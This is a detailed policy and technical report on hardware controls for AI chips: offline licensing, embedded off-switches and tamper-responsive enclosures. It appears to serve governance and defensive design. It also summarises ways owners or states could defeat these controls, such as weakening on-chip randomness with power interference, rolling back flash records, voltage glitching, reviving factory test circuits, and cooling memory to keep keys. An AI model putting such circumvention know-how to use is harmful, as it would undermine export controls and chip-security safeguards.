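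Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six. The chip would need secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that the owner can't rewrite, and Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Owners of chips already sold would have little reason to install the update, so Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

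### After the allowance runs out

In Petrie's design, a chip without a licence does no computation at all. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, it runs at 1% of its normal performance. That is too slow for almost any AI work, but a smuggler with 100,000 chips with expired licences would still have the computing power of about 1,000 licensed ones, though they would have to house and run all 100,000 to get it.

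*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button, because an international body could halt large-scale AI development by refusing to renew licences. Each chip would keep working until it had used up its allowance, so the delay before the pause took effect would depend on how much unused allowance owners held.

### The precedent from Intel

Intel's On Demand programme, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a deployed example, sold licences that unlocked parts of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. The processors contained extra circuits for jobs such as moving and analysing data, and these stayed off until the customer paid. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could unlock a feature permanently or pay based on use. Intel's documentation describes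 an attestation service that could verify two certificates from the processor, one for its state and one for its meter.

On Demand therefore had working versions of much of what an offline licence needs, but it faced much weaker attackers. A customer who bypassed it would have gained an optional feature and risked a lawsuit from Intel. An unlicensed Xeon also still worked as an ordinary processor. An unlicensed AI chip would be nearly worthless, so its owner would have a far stronger reason to attack the lock.

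Intel's programme also did badly as a business. Critics objected that customers had already paid for the circuits when they bought the processor. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Xeon 6 lacks the feature, and Intel archived the public code in November 2025. Tom's Hardware concludes that Intel has abandoned the programme, although Ansari called it commercially viable in April 2026. A government could require licensing even if customers objected, but a chip maker would have trouble introducing it voluntarily.

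### Random numbers and used licences

The random number in a request must be unpredictable, because an old licence works again if its number repeats. With 128 random bits, this will practically never happen by accident. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10^−25.

The main danger is that an attacker makes the chip's random numbers less random. Chips often produce these numbers with ring oscillators, loops of circuits whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably. In 2009, two researchers at Cambridge showed that interference on the power supply could suppress this variation. On one secure microcontroller, they cut the number of possible outputs from 2^64 to about 3,300. If an AI chip had the same weakness, an owner who had saved 50 old licences could expect one of them to match the chip's number after about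 66 requests. The usual defences are to combine several independent sources of randomness and to make the chip wait between requests.

The version with serial numbers avoids this problem but needs memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. If the chip keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the record before using a licence, restore it afterwards and use the licence again. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

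Petrie proposes recording each licence in fuses, as the chip already does for its minimum firmware version. Fuses are permanent but scarce, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, every licence would have to last at least 11 days for 100 bits to cover three years. Each restart would also use up a licence, because a chip in Petrie's design loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. An operator who restarted a chip every week would use up the 100 bits in less than two years.

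The random-number variant doesn't need a record of past licences, but the owner has to contact the issuer after every restart. It is probably the better choice for a chip with few spare fuses and a good internet connection.

### Counting and stopping

When the allowance is counted in clock cycles, an owner gains nothing by slowing the chip's clock, because the work slows too. The attack works only if the meter and the arithmetic circuits use different clocks, or if someone interferes with the wires that carry the count. Petrie proposes comparing readings from several meters. A mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as loss of the remaining allowance, or an attacker could keep trying until the readings happened to agree.

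The chip also has to halt when its allowance runs out. In a firmware design, a control processor enforces this by regularly comparing the meter with the allowance. An attacker who can make the processor skip this comparison doesn't need to forge a licence or tamper with the meter. Petrie suggests tying the comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to disable, but how to do this depends on details of the chip that Nvidia doesn't publish.

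Nvidia has some experience with such limits. In 2021, it began selling graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Petrie rightly thinks a licence check would be simpler to build, because it doesn't have to recognise a type of workload. But the mining limit is a discouraging precedent for enforcement, because miners could remove it with software that cost nothing per card. Within weeks of the first release, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners could download software that restored full speed.

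### Saved-up usage

A meter that counts work rather than time lets an owner save unused allowance for later. Suppose an issuer grants each chip 30 days of full-speed work every 30 days, but the owner uses only half. After a year of continuous power, each chip has about 180 days of full-speed work saved. If the issuer then stopped renewing, an owner with 10,000 of these chips could still train a model on them at full speed for about six months.

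Unused licence files create the same problem. Petrie proposes that before sending more licences, the issuer should require attested proof that the owner has used the old ones. With random numbers, the owner can't stockpile files, because each licence is issued for a single request. But the owner may still be able to load licences early and let the allowance build up inside the chip. In both of Petrie's designs, a new licence adds to the existing allowance, and neither sets an upper limit.

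An easy improvement would be to cap the meter. A 30-day licence could top it up to 30 days instead of adding 30 days to whatever was left, so the owner would never have more than one licence's worth of licensed work remaining.

Designers could also make the meter run whenever the chip has power, even when idle. Since switching off the power erases the allowance, the owner couldn't pause the countdown, and a 30-day licence would last about 30 days. The chip would only need to measure the time since it accepted the licence, not keep track of the date. Its internal oscillator might run 10% slow, but this would add only about three days. Lawful owners would have to renew licences more often for chips that had been sitting idle, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a predictable cut-off.

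### How long a licence should last

Short-lived licences let an issuer stop a chip quickly, but they create more work for operators. Weekly licences for 100,000 chips would mean 5.2 million licences a year. Petrie wanted lawful owners to barely notice the system, and most of the requesting and loading of licences could be automated.

The bigger difficulty is that large training jobs use thousands of chips together, and one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If 10,000 chips had weekly licences with evenly spread expiry times, about one licence would run out every minute. The job would hardly progress if each chip had to stop and wait for a reply. The chips therefore need to load each new licence before the old one runs out.

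Stored licences make operations smoother, but they also let a hostile owner keep using the chips for longer. Four stored weekly licences give the owner as much time as one four-week licence. When choosing a policy, an issuer should therefore consider the total work an owner could do without further approval, counting all stored licences, and not just the length of each licence.

### From one check to thousands

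Firmware licensing has a single point of failure because one processor checks one signature and issues one stop command. An attacker with good laboratory equipment can concentrate on that processor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, acknowledges this weakness in the 2024 design. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die, each of which checks its own licence.

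When the chip powers on, each block generates a 128-bit random number and waits for a licence that contains it. A control processor on the chip collects the numbers and later delivers the licences. Tampering with this processor wouldn't help the owner, because each block checks the licence's signature itself with its hardwired public key.

Each block also performs essential logic, a small piece of ordinary work that the chip can't do without. For example, the block might contain a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block's allowance reaches zero, the switch stops working, and any computation that depends on it fails. The designers would place the licence circuit's transistors beside those of the switch, so that anyone trying to cut out the licence circuit would risk damaging the switch.

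If some of the chip's arithmetic units had no block on their data paths, an owner could bypass the blocks by writing software that used only those units. The paper therefore calls for an audit of the chip's layout to confirm that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks.

### Checking the circuit budget

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks ECDSA signatures. The paper cites a compact published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need

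10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The arithmetic is right, but the paper also treats this as the share of the die's area. That holds only if the blocks pack their transistors as tightly as the rest of the chip. At half the density, they would take up 1%, or about 8 square millimetres.

The estimate for each block also leaves little room. After the signature circuit, about 4,000 transistors remain. The random number generator may need only 70, but storing a 128-bit number could take more than half of the remainder, at around 20 transistors per bit. The block also needs an allowance counter. The paper suggests adding spare copies of that counter and sensors for voltage disturbances, but these would probably not fit.

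Blocks this small leave little room for defences, but doubling the size of every block would bring the total to only 1% of the H100's transistors, so transistor count isn't a serious obstacle. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout without slowing the chip down may be harder. The paper suggests placing them where timing is less tight and notes that they could complicate the physical design.

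Nobody can judge these trade-offs from test results yet, because the paper reports no simulation, trial on a reprogrammable chip or test in silicon. In April 2026, Ansari put embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

### What redundancy protects against

The off-switch is meant mainly to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main attacker in its threat model is a secret non-state project with $1 billion, enough to spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal.

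Redundancy is very effective against an attacker who alters chips one circuit at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks on a chip, and each edit works without causing damage 99.9% of the time. The chance that all the edits work is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. For a 50% chance of success, each edit would have to work 99.986% of the time. The edits would also take a long time. At one hour per edit, a single machine would need about seven months to finish one chip, and 10,000 chips would take 5,700 machine-years.

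The calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. Several attacks don't work that way.

| Attack | Firmware licensing | Thousands of identical blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Editing circuits | A few edits per chip | Thousands of edits per chip |
| Disturbing the voltage | One check to defeat | Many checks, which may all share a power supply |
| Flaw in the licence logic | Opens the whole fleet, but an update can fix it | Opens the whole fleet, and no update can fix it |
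| Stolen issuer key | Opens every chip that accepts the key | The same |

A design flaw is the worst case for the embedded version, because a sequence of signals that wrongly raised one block's allowance would do the same to every identical block on every chip. Factory test circuits are a likely place for such a flaw. Manufacturers build them into chips to read and set stored values while looking for defects. An owner who could turn these circuits back on might be able to fill every allowance counter without a valid signature.

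A voltage disturbance can also affect many blocks at once. The paper proposes that blocks run their important checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't coincide with all of them. This should help, though only an experiment on a real chip could show how much.

To guard against design flaws, the paper recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip. Suppose there are four types, each with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws were independent and an attacker had to defeat every type, the chance of complete failure would be one in 10,000. But if one team designed all four types with the same software and connected them to the same test circuits, the types could easily share a flaw, and the chance might be much closer to 10%.

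Redundancy does not protect against a stolen issuer key, since every block will accept the forged licences. Nor does it help if someone inserts a bypass into the master design, because the factory copies that design thousands of times onto each chip. The paper suggests auditing the final design and dismantling a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

Ansari also points out that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Ansari prefers a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure for international verification. For domestic rules with cooperative owners, Ansari prefers the performance counters that GPUs already have. A chip could have both the blocks and an enclosure, since the off-switch paper lists secure enclosures among its countermeasures. An attacker would then have to get through the enclosure before starting on the blocks.

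### Getting licences to every block

The blocks make renewal more cumbersome, because each has its own random number. The paper says that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of these numbers, but that covers only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would have to send 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 chips would have to send 16 gigabytes.

A 16-gigabyte file of licence requests is small for a connected data centre but a serious problem for an air-gapped one. The requests contain random numbers, which look the same as encrypted data, so guards couldn't easily tell whether the file held requests or stolen model weights. A one-way link into the site wouldn't be enough, because the site has to send requests out before it can receive licences.

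The paper offers another type of block, which replaces the random number with the block's identity and a permanent count of the licences it has used. The issuer can predict both values, so it can send licences without receiving anything from the site. But the issuer then has no proof that the owner used the previous licences. An owner could leave half its chips idle, collect their licences as usual and save them to use after the issuer stopped sending more. The operator of an air-gapped site would have to either allow some data out, preferably after inspection, or persuade the issuer to accept this risk.

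The issuer's workload grows too. The paper's calculations assume two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is about 230,000 signatures a second. Weekly licences would reduce this to about 17,000. An issuer could also sign one short summary of all the requests from a chip and give each block a proof that its request was included. The blocks would need extra circuitry to check the proof.

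### False alarms and broken blocks

Putting thousands of locks on a chip also makes it more likely to fail for a lawful owner. If one block in a million broke during a chip's working life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would be affected. At one in 100,000, it would be nearly 10%. Manufacturers can work around some faults found at the factory. For example, Nvidia sells H100s with only 132 of their 144 processing clusters switched on, so it can leave defective ones off. A block that failed during a training run would be more disruptive.

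Sensors need to be even more reliable. The paper suggests that a block could reset its allowance to zero when it detects a voltage disturbance. If each sensor gave one false alarm every 100 years, a chip with 10,000 sensors would have 100 a year, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would have about two a minute. To reduce this to one a month across the cluster, each sensor would have to average more than eight million years between false alarms.

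Designers could let a chip keep working with a few locked blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat. A better compromise would be to reset a block only when several sensors detect a disturbance at once, because random errors rarely happen together and a deliberate disturbance is likely to affect several sensors.

The chip should also stop cleanly. According to the paper, a locked block makes the overall computation faulty. This is a good way to frustrate a thief, but it could ruin a lawful training run if nobody noticed the errors. The control processor could warn the owner and halt the chip before any block's allowance ran out. This feature wouldn't need much protection, since an owner who disabled it would gain nothing.

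### When the issuer fails

A chip can't distinguish an outage at the issuer from a refusal, because no new licence arrives in either case. So a lawful owner can't keep running through an outage for longer than a smuggler can keep running after the issuer cuts them off. With seven-day licences that owners renew halfway through, a lawful owner could keep running through any outage of up to three and a half days.

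The paper recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore contact by other means, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. A grace period after expiry would give lawful owners more time, but if the chip keeps running at full speed, a three-day grace period has the same effect as making the licence three days longer. A grace period is more useful if the chip needs an emergency signature from a second organisation to enter it, because that organisation could confirm that the issuer was out of action.

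Requiring signatures from more than one issuer, but not all of them, can protect against both outages and key theft. Suppose three organisations are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of one another. If the chip needs signatures from any two, licences are unavailable only about 0.03% of the time, and a thief must steal two keys. If it needs all three, licences are unavailable about 3% of the time, which is worse than with a single issuer. The organisations must also be separate in practice, because three agencies that use the same cloud provider may all fail on the same day.

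A hacked issuer could be more dangerous than an offline one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the power to restrict AI chips would make a monitoring agency a target for attackers who want to disrupt lawful work. An attacker could do this without stealing the signing key, by blocking requests or removing an owner from the list of approved customers. The owner's chips would then stop when their allowance ran out.

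The issuer may also be hostile from the start. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states won't accept another government having the power to switch off their chips. CNAS suggested that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew licences, but neither would reassure a foreign buyer if both were American. Petrie thinks manufacturers could deliver licences through their existing servers but shouldn't decide whether to grant them, because they have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity from refusing a customer. Spreading the decision among several governments would reduce any one country's power, but according to Ansari, nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

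Petrie suggests that Nvidia and other chip makers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise rule out. Those customers would also have to accept chips that need a licence. A company with no other source of good chips probably would, but a government that planned to run hospitals or military systems on them would be risking more.

Slowing chips when their licences expire, instead of shutting them down, could reduce the damage, but the right speed is hard to choose. At RAND's figure of 1% of full speed, a hospital system that normally answers in two seconds would take more than three minutes. At 20%, it would take ten seconds, which might be tolerable, but a smuggler with 100,000 expired chips would have the equivalent of 20,000 working ones.

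It may be better to restrict only one capability, which O'Gara and colleagues note a throttle could do. If an expired chip lost its fast connections to other servers but kept those within its own, the hospital could still run a model that fits on one server, while a smuggler would find it much harder to train a large model across thousands of chips. This protection may weaken over time. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Cutting these fast connections also wouldn't stop the smuggler from running existing models on every server.

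The embedded off-switch would be hard to adapt to this kind of fallback. Its blocks stop essential logic completely, so designers would have to leave part of the chip without blocks, or give that part blocks that never expire. They would have to choose that part before manufacture, and no later update could shrink it if it turned out to be enough for dangerous work.

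## Physical enclosures that detect or answer tampering

An attacker who can reach a chip's surface, or the wires beside it, has a much better chance of defeating a licence check or an off-switch. An enclosure is a barrier that keeps tools away from those parts, usually with sensors that detect a break-in. Banks have used enclosures around small security modules for decades, but those for AI accelerators are still a proposal.

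At the factory, a controller inside a typical tamper-responsive enclosure measures a physical property of the barrier, such as its electrical resistance, and stores the result as a reference. It then repeats the measurement for the rest of the device's life. If a new result differs from the reference by more than a set threshold, the controller responds, for example by erasing keys. A lower threshold catches smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms, because heat, vibration and ageing also change the measurements.

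### Sensing a break-in

| Method | What it detects | Speed | Battery? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Cuts, holes and short circuits in the barrier | Milliseconds | Yes | A skilled attacker may bypass the lines |
| Light, temperature and voltage sensors | Light in a dark case, abnormal heat or cold, disturbed power | Milliseconds for light and voltage, longer for temperature | Yes | Each covers only one kind of attack |
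| Radio sensing | Objects that enter or move inside a metal case | Milliseconds to about a second, depending on bandwidth | Yes | Fans cause false alarms, and some positions are poorly covered |
| PUF enclosure, whose own structure yields a key | Damage to the barrier, even with the power off | Seconds, at start-up | No | Too slow to stop an attack on a running device |

The standard method in high-end bank modules is a mesh of long conducting lines that zig-zag through the barrier so closely that a drill can hardly miss them. Cutting a line raises its resistance, and bridging two lines lowers it. Other meshes detect tampering through changes in capacitance, the ability of neighbouring lines to hold charge, which shifts if a tool disturbs the material between them.

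Makers turned to meshes after simpler barriers failed. According to *Tamper Resistance*, attackers avoided lid switches by cutting through the casing. Makers then set the electronics in a block of hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could remove it. IBM's 4758, a leading security module of the early 2000s, had a mesh of four overlapping zig-zag patterns in a sheet of urethane. IBM surrounded the sheet with a chemically similar material to make the lines hard to find. Simpler meshes are weaker. In 2018, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a battery-powered chip behind wires set in epoxy, showing that good laboratory technique can defeat such wires while the device is running.

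Other sensors cover attacks that may leave the mesh intact. A light sensor can detect that someone has opened a sealed case, and a voltage sensor can detect fault injection. A temperature sensor can detect cooling, which makes memory chips keep their contents longer after the power goes off. Below about −20°C, some chips hold data for several seconds, and at liquid nitrogen temperature they hold it for minutes, so cutting the power no longer erases the keys quickly.

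Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of independent sensors, any of which could trigger the response, so that an attacker couldn't disable the whole system by attacking a single point. But extra sensors add false alarms, and temperature sensors would be especially hard to calibrate on an accelerator because the chip heats up quickly whenever it starts a large job.

### Radio sensing

A mesh has to cover the whole surface, which is difficult for something the size of a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) proposes monitoring the interior instead. One antenna inside a metal case sends a signal to another, and the signal reflects off everything in the case. Inserting a needle, raising the lid or moving a cable changes the reflections, so they no longer match a recorded reference. Engineers could add this system to existing machines and record a new reference after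 an authorised repair.

To test a prototype, the team had a robot push needles through small holes in a lid. In an empty metal box, the radio detected needles 0.1 millimetres wide once they were 16 millimetres inside. In a running server, with its fans and temperature swings, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre wide at a depth of 40 millimetres over 10 days.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a later version in a desktop computer by inserting a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 positions. The radio detected every insertion when it used 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, but signals that wide can interfere with other radio users. With 20 megahertz, it missed 77% of the insertions.

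A running fan also disrupted the narrowband version, raising the share of measurements that gave a false alarm from zero to 83%. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the radio then missed 77% of the needles. When the team added a panel of 64 small reflectors and adjusted it until the fan had little effect on the signal, false alarms fell to 2.4%, with 20% of needles missed. Resetting the threshold removed the remaining false alarms but raised the misses to 23%.

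These results are promising for a prototype but not good enough for a device that destroys itself. At one measurement a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day. The misses depended on where the needle went in, so an attacker with an identical machine might be able to find a position that works. Changing the reflectors secretly and at random would make this harder. Both teams tested only metal needles, so it is unclear whether the radio would detect a plastic or glass tool.

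### Enclosures that contain their own key

Meshes and radio systems need a battery that lasts as long as the device, because an attacker could otherwise cut the power and work undisturbed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest avoiding the battery with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or structure whose random physical variations yield a secret key.

In one design, a foil containing a grid of electrodes wraps around the circuit board. Tiny manufacturing differences give each part of the grid a slightly different capacitance. When the device starts, a circuit inside the foil measures these values, converts them into a key and uses the key to decrypt the device's other secrets. The device doesn't store the key, so there is no key to steal while the power is off. If someone has drilled through the foil, the measurements produce the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

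The key has to survive changes in temperature but not a drilled hole, a conflict that *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". Engineers address it with an error-correcting code, which repairs a limited number of wrong measurements using extra data stored on the device. But the same code can help an attacker who has damaged only part of the foil.

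Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated that a practical grid needs at least 459 measuring points, each giving three bits, to provide 128-bit security, meaning that an attacker would need about 2^128 guesses. That is 1,377 raw bits, nearly 11 times the length of a 128-bit key. They showed that 1,400 points would be enough if the break-in destroyed 18% of the values, or 36% under more pessimistic assumptions about the attacker. That guarantee would not cover a probe thin enough to damage only 5%. They also showed that one earlier implementation must either leak information about its key or be insecure in some other way.

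Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key may take seconds, so a PUF enclosure still needs faster sensors while the accelerator is running. The key is also in ordinary circuits then, where an attacker might read it. Designers would have to arrange the enclosure so that nobody could reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

For governance, a more basic problem is that losing the key stops an accelerator only if the chip can't run without the data the key decrypts. If that data were firmware shared by every chip, an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak. Encrypting settings that are unique to each chip would be better, unless the attacker could work them out by testing the chip.

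### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

The right response to a break-in depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects secret keys or model weights, the device should erase them. Erasure is quick in a bank module, where the keys take up little memory, but an accelerator holds far more secret data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections for model weights, notes that sensitive data must be unencrypted while a chip computes with it. It therefore calls for tamper protection wherever such data exists, including the processing cores, and leaves the choice of method to each organisation's risk assessment.

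Nvidia's GPUs don't encrypt their own memory while running, so erasing a key wouldn't protect weights already loaded there. The chip would have to overwrite them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can write about 3 terabytes a second, so overwriting all of it would take about 27 milliseconds, provided the chip still had power.

Erasing the keys also helps inspectors detect tampering, because the chip can no longer sign attestation reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator frequently report that it is intact and that inspectors investigate any that stop reporting.

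An owner who wants to escape a licence requirement may not care about the chip's secrets. The arithmetic circuits still work after the enclosure erases the keys, and the owner might be able to run them with other firmware. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip itself before anyone can remove the licence requirement.

Petrie and Aarne describe several proposals for disabling a chip after someone breaks into its enclosure. The easiest to retrofit is probably a set of capacitors that charge during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into the chip after a break-in. This needs extra circuits but no change to the main die. A more experimental option would destroy parts of the chip with heat from a reactive material. Manufacturers could add the material during packaging, but it would complicate production and might be unsafe if badly designed.

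Antifuses, the one-time links that could also record used licences, can't be added to a finished chip. Designers would have to spread thousands or millions of them through the die and make the arithmetic circuits stop working once the antifuses were set. The method works only if nobody can reverse the damage cheaply. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed as an open question whether an automated ion beam could repair antifuses quickly.

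Armed forces have long used self-destruct charges to protect sensitive equipment. One American cipher machine of the Second World War came with them, and some military devices keep their memory chips in steel cans with a charge just large enough to destroy the chips. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), a hardware developer argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys and reports eight tests with explosives. Four destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and three failed or had unclear results. These results don't yet support the developer's claim that the method is reliable, and because the tests compared different arrangements, they don't give a failure rate for any one design. A product would need permits for storage and handling, and proof that it was safe to ship.

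Any self-destruct mechanism would need many more trials. In the earlier example with invented prices, a state that valued a freed chip at $300,000 would be deterred only if its attacks succeeded less than 11% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a mechanism fails less often than that, engineers would need 26 successful trials in a row. Those trials would measure only accidental failures. Only adversarial testing can show how well the mechanism resists an expert who tries to disable it before it fires.

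### The record of security modules

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and licensed laboratories test products against it. At level 2, a module must show evidence of tampering. At level 3, it must also erase its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 requires a barrier that detects penetration from any direction, along with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

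Staat and colleagues compare two products. Amazon's level 3 module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, at level 4, has a security mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. *Tamper Resistance* describes a "huge gap" between the two levels and says that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily. IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest.

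In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and the security company Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of the four. Neither company publishes much about its protections, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the designs would work as enclosures for an accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne add that someone did break an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, which was the first commercial product to reach level 4. Ross Anderson and a group of students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 without finding a way to attack the hardware, but they succeeded through its banking software. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of valid commands that made the module reveal keys. Other high-end modules have also failed because of software flaws.

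These enclosures have a good record, and *Tamper Resistance* says the best modules "withstand all known types of physical attack". But the record only covers published attacks. A state laboratory that had learned to open a 4758 would have had good reason to keep the method secret.

The 2024 interim report left open whether states could defeat the best current enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that they probably can. They don't cite a specific break-in, and they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost is the more important unknown, because it determines whether attacking a whole fleet would be worthwhile.

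### Seals and inspectors' equipment

For treaties that need only tamper evidence, Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have cameras already.

Seals have a much worse record than bank modules. Petrie and Aarne cite tests by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which found that people with simple tools could quickly defeat most of the many types of seal tested. Petrie and Aarne still think seals could be useful, because it would be hard to defeat them on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Combining seals with other kinds of protection would make this even harder.

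Arms-control inspectors also need to be confident that nobody has altered their equipment while the host country held it. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, inspectors who brought equipment had to send it ahead 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and then kept it in a building it controlled between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) says that detecting such tampering remains an open problem in arms control. The problem is worse for a sealed accelerator, which would spend its whole working life in a building that the host controls.

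### Heat, cables and repairs

Bank modules give off little heat, so makers can bury them in epoxy, but an Nvidia B200 can produce 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, carrying 700 watts away from an 820-square-millimetre die, would be 42°C hotter on its inner face than on its outer face. A chip could tolerate that difference, and a thinner wall would reduce it.

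The sensing layer is a bigger obstacle to cooling than the metal. Meshes and PUF foils usually contain plastic, which conducts heat roughly 2,000 times less well than copper. With the same die and power, a plastic layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the die more than 400°C hotter. Anything between the die and its cooler therefore has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let the heat out through the wall. Liquid-cooling a B200 takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C, and the pipes that carry it need openings in the barrier. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting the openings with a layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. Another option is a sealed loop of coolant that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. This needs no openings for coolant, but the pump is inside, so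 repairing it means opening the enclosure.

An enclosure for air-cooled servers would need a wall that lets air through. Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that has no straight path for a tool and whose exact shape a radio sensor could monitor. The fans might also cause fewer false alarms if they stayed outside the foam.

Cables create more openings. A bank module exchanges short messages through a few connections, whereas a B200 exchanges up to 1.8 terabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. Even slight distortion can corrupt signals that fast, so engineers can't simply route them through a long, winding gap in the barrier. Engineers also have to encrypt whatever crosses the barrier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's. If the chip's memory were outside the barrier, encrypting its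 traffic too would take about 11%.

Repairs are the hardest problem for large enclosures, since Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open one after sealing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of accelerators fail each year. The chance of at least one failure in an enclosure within a year is then 5% with one accelerator, 34% with eight, and 98% with 72.

Makers of bank modules reduced this problem by keeping batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core. Accelerator makers could do the same with fans and power supplies. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators. A rack of 72 would lose about ten in three years at the same invented failure rate. Spares would work better in a rack like the NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grid of AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

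### Chip, board, tray, rack or building

| Boundary | What one successful break-in exposes | Maintenance | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One accelerator | Staff replace a faulty chip's board as they do now | Slowest, because the chip maker has to design it in |
| Board | One accelerator and the hardware that monitors it | Staff replace the whole sealed unit | Slow, because each model needs its own enclosure |
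| Tray | Usually four to eight accelerators | One fault can take the whole tray out of use | Faster, especially with standard tray sizes |
| Rack | 72 accelerators in an NVL72 | Failures are almost certain, so the rack needs spares | Faster still, with less work inside the servers |
| Data centre | Thousands of accelerators | Normal repairs, but every technician needs supervision | Fastest, because guards and cameras are often there already |

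A barrier built into the chip itself leaves the least exposed to an attacker. Manufacturers could add it early in the supply chain, before anyone could divert unprotected parts. Smartcard makers have used a similar barrier since 1995, a sensor line that zig-zags across the top of the chip. But the line doesn't protect a chip that is switched off. According to *Tamper Resistance*, an attacker can then get through it with a focused ion beam, a machine that laboratories rent out for about $100 an hour. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that the smallest features of AI chips are below the resolution of most such machines, which makes these chips harder targets.

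The 2024 flexHEG design puts each accelerator in its own enclosure with a secure processor. This makes repairs simple and limits what an attacker gains from each break-in, but it leaves the least room for coolant and cables. In an NVL72 rack, more than 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs to the switches. A barrier around each board would have to let those connections through, whereas one around the whole rack would keep them all inside.

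A rack enclosure has a larger surface to protect, and a single successful attack frees 72 GPUs. In the break-even model, the attacker's cost per GPU is therefore the cost of opening the enclosure divided by 72. If opening a sealed board cost $50,000 and opening a sealed rack cost $500,000, the rack would be the cheaper target, at about $7,000 per GPU.

A boundary around the whole building works only if the verifier trusts the people who control entry. A company might accept a domestic regulator's guards, but a state would probably not let foreign guards control entry to its most sensitive data centre.

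The best boundary depends on how soon governments need it and whether they have to stop an overt adversary. For verification, tamper-evident trays or racks are the most realistic start. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that a solution would be ready to deploy in one to three years. Enforcement would need a self-destruct mechanism close to the chip, preferably inside a larger enclosure that makes it harder to bring tools near. Petrie and Aarne recommend such layering, which would also let designers put a slower physical unclonable function (PUF) in one barrier and fast sensors in another.

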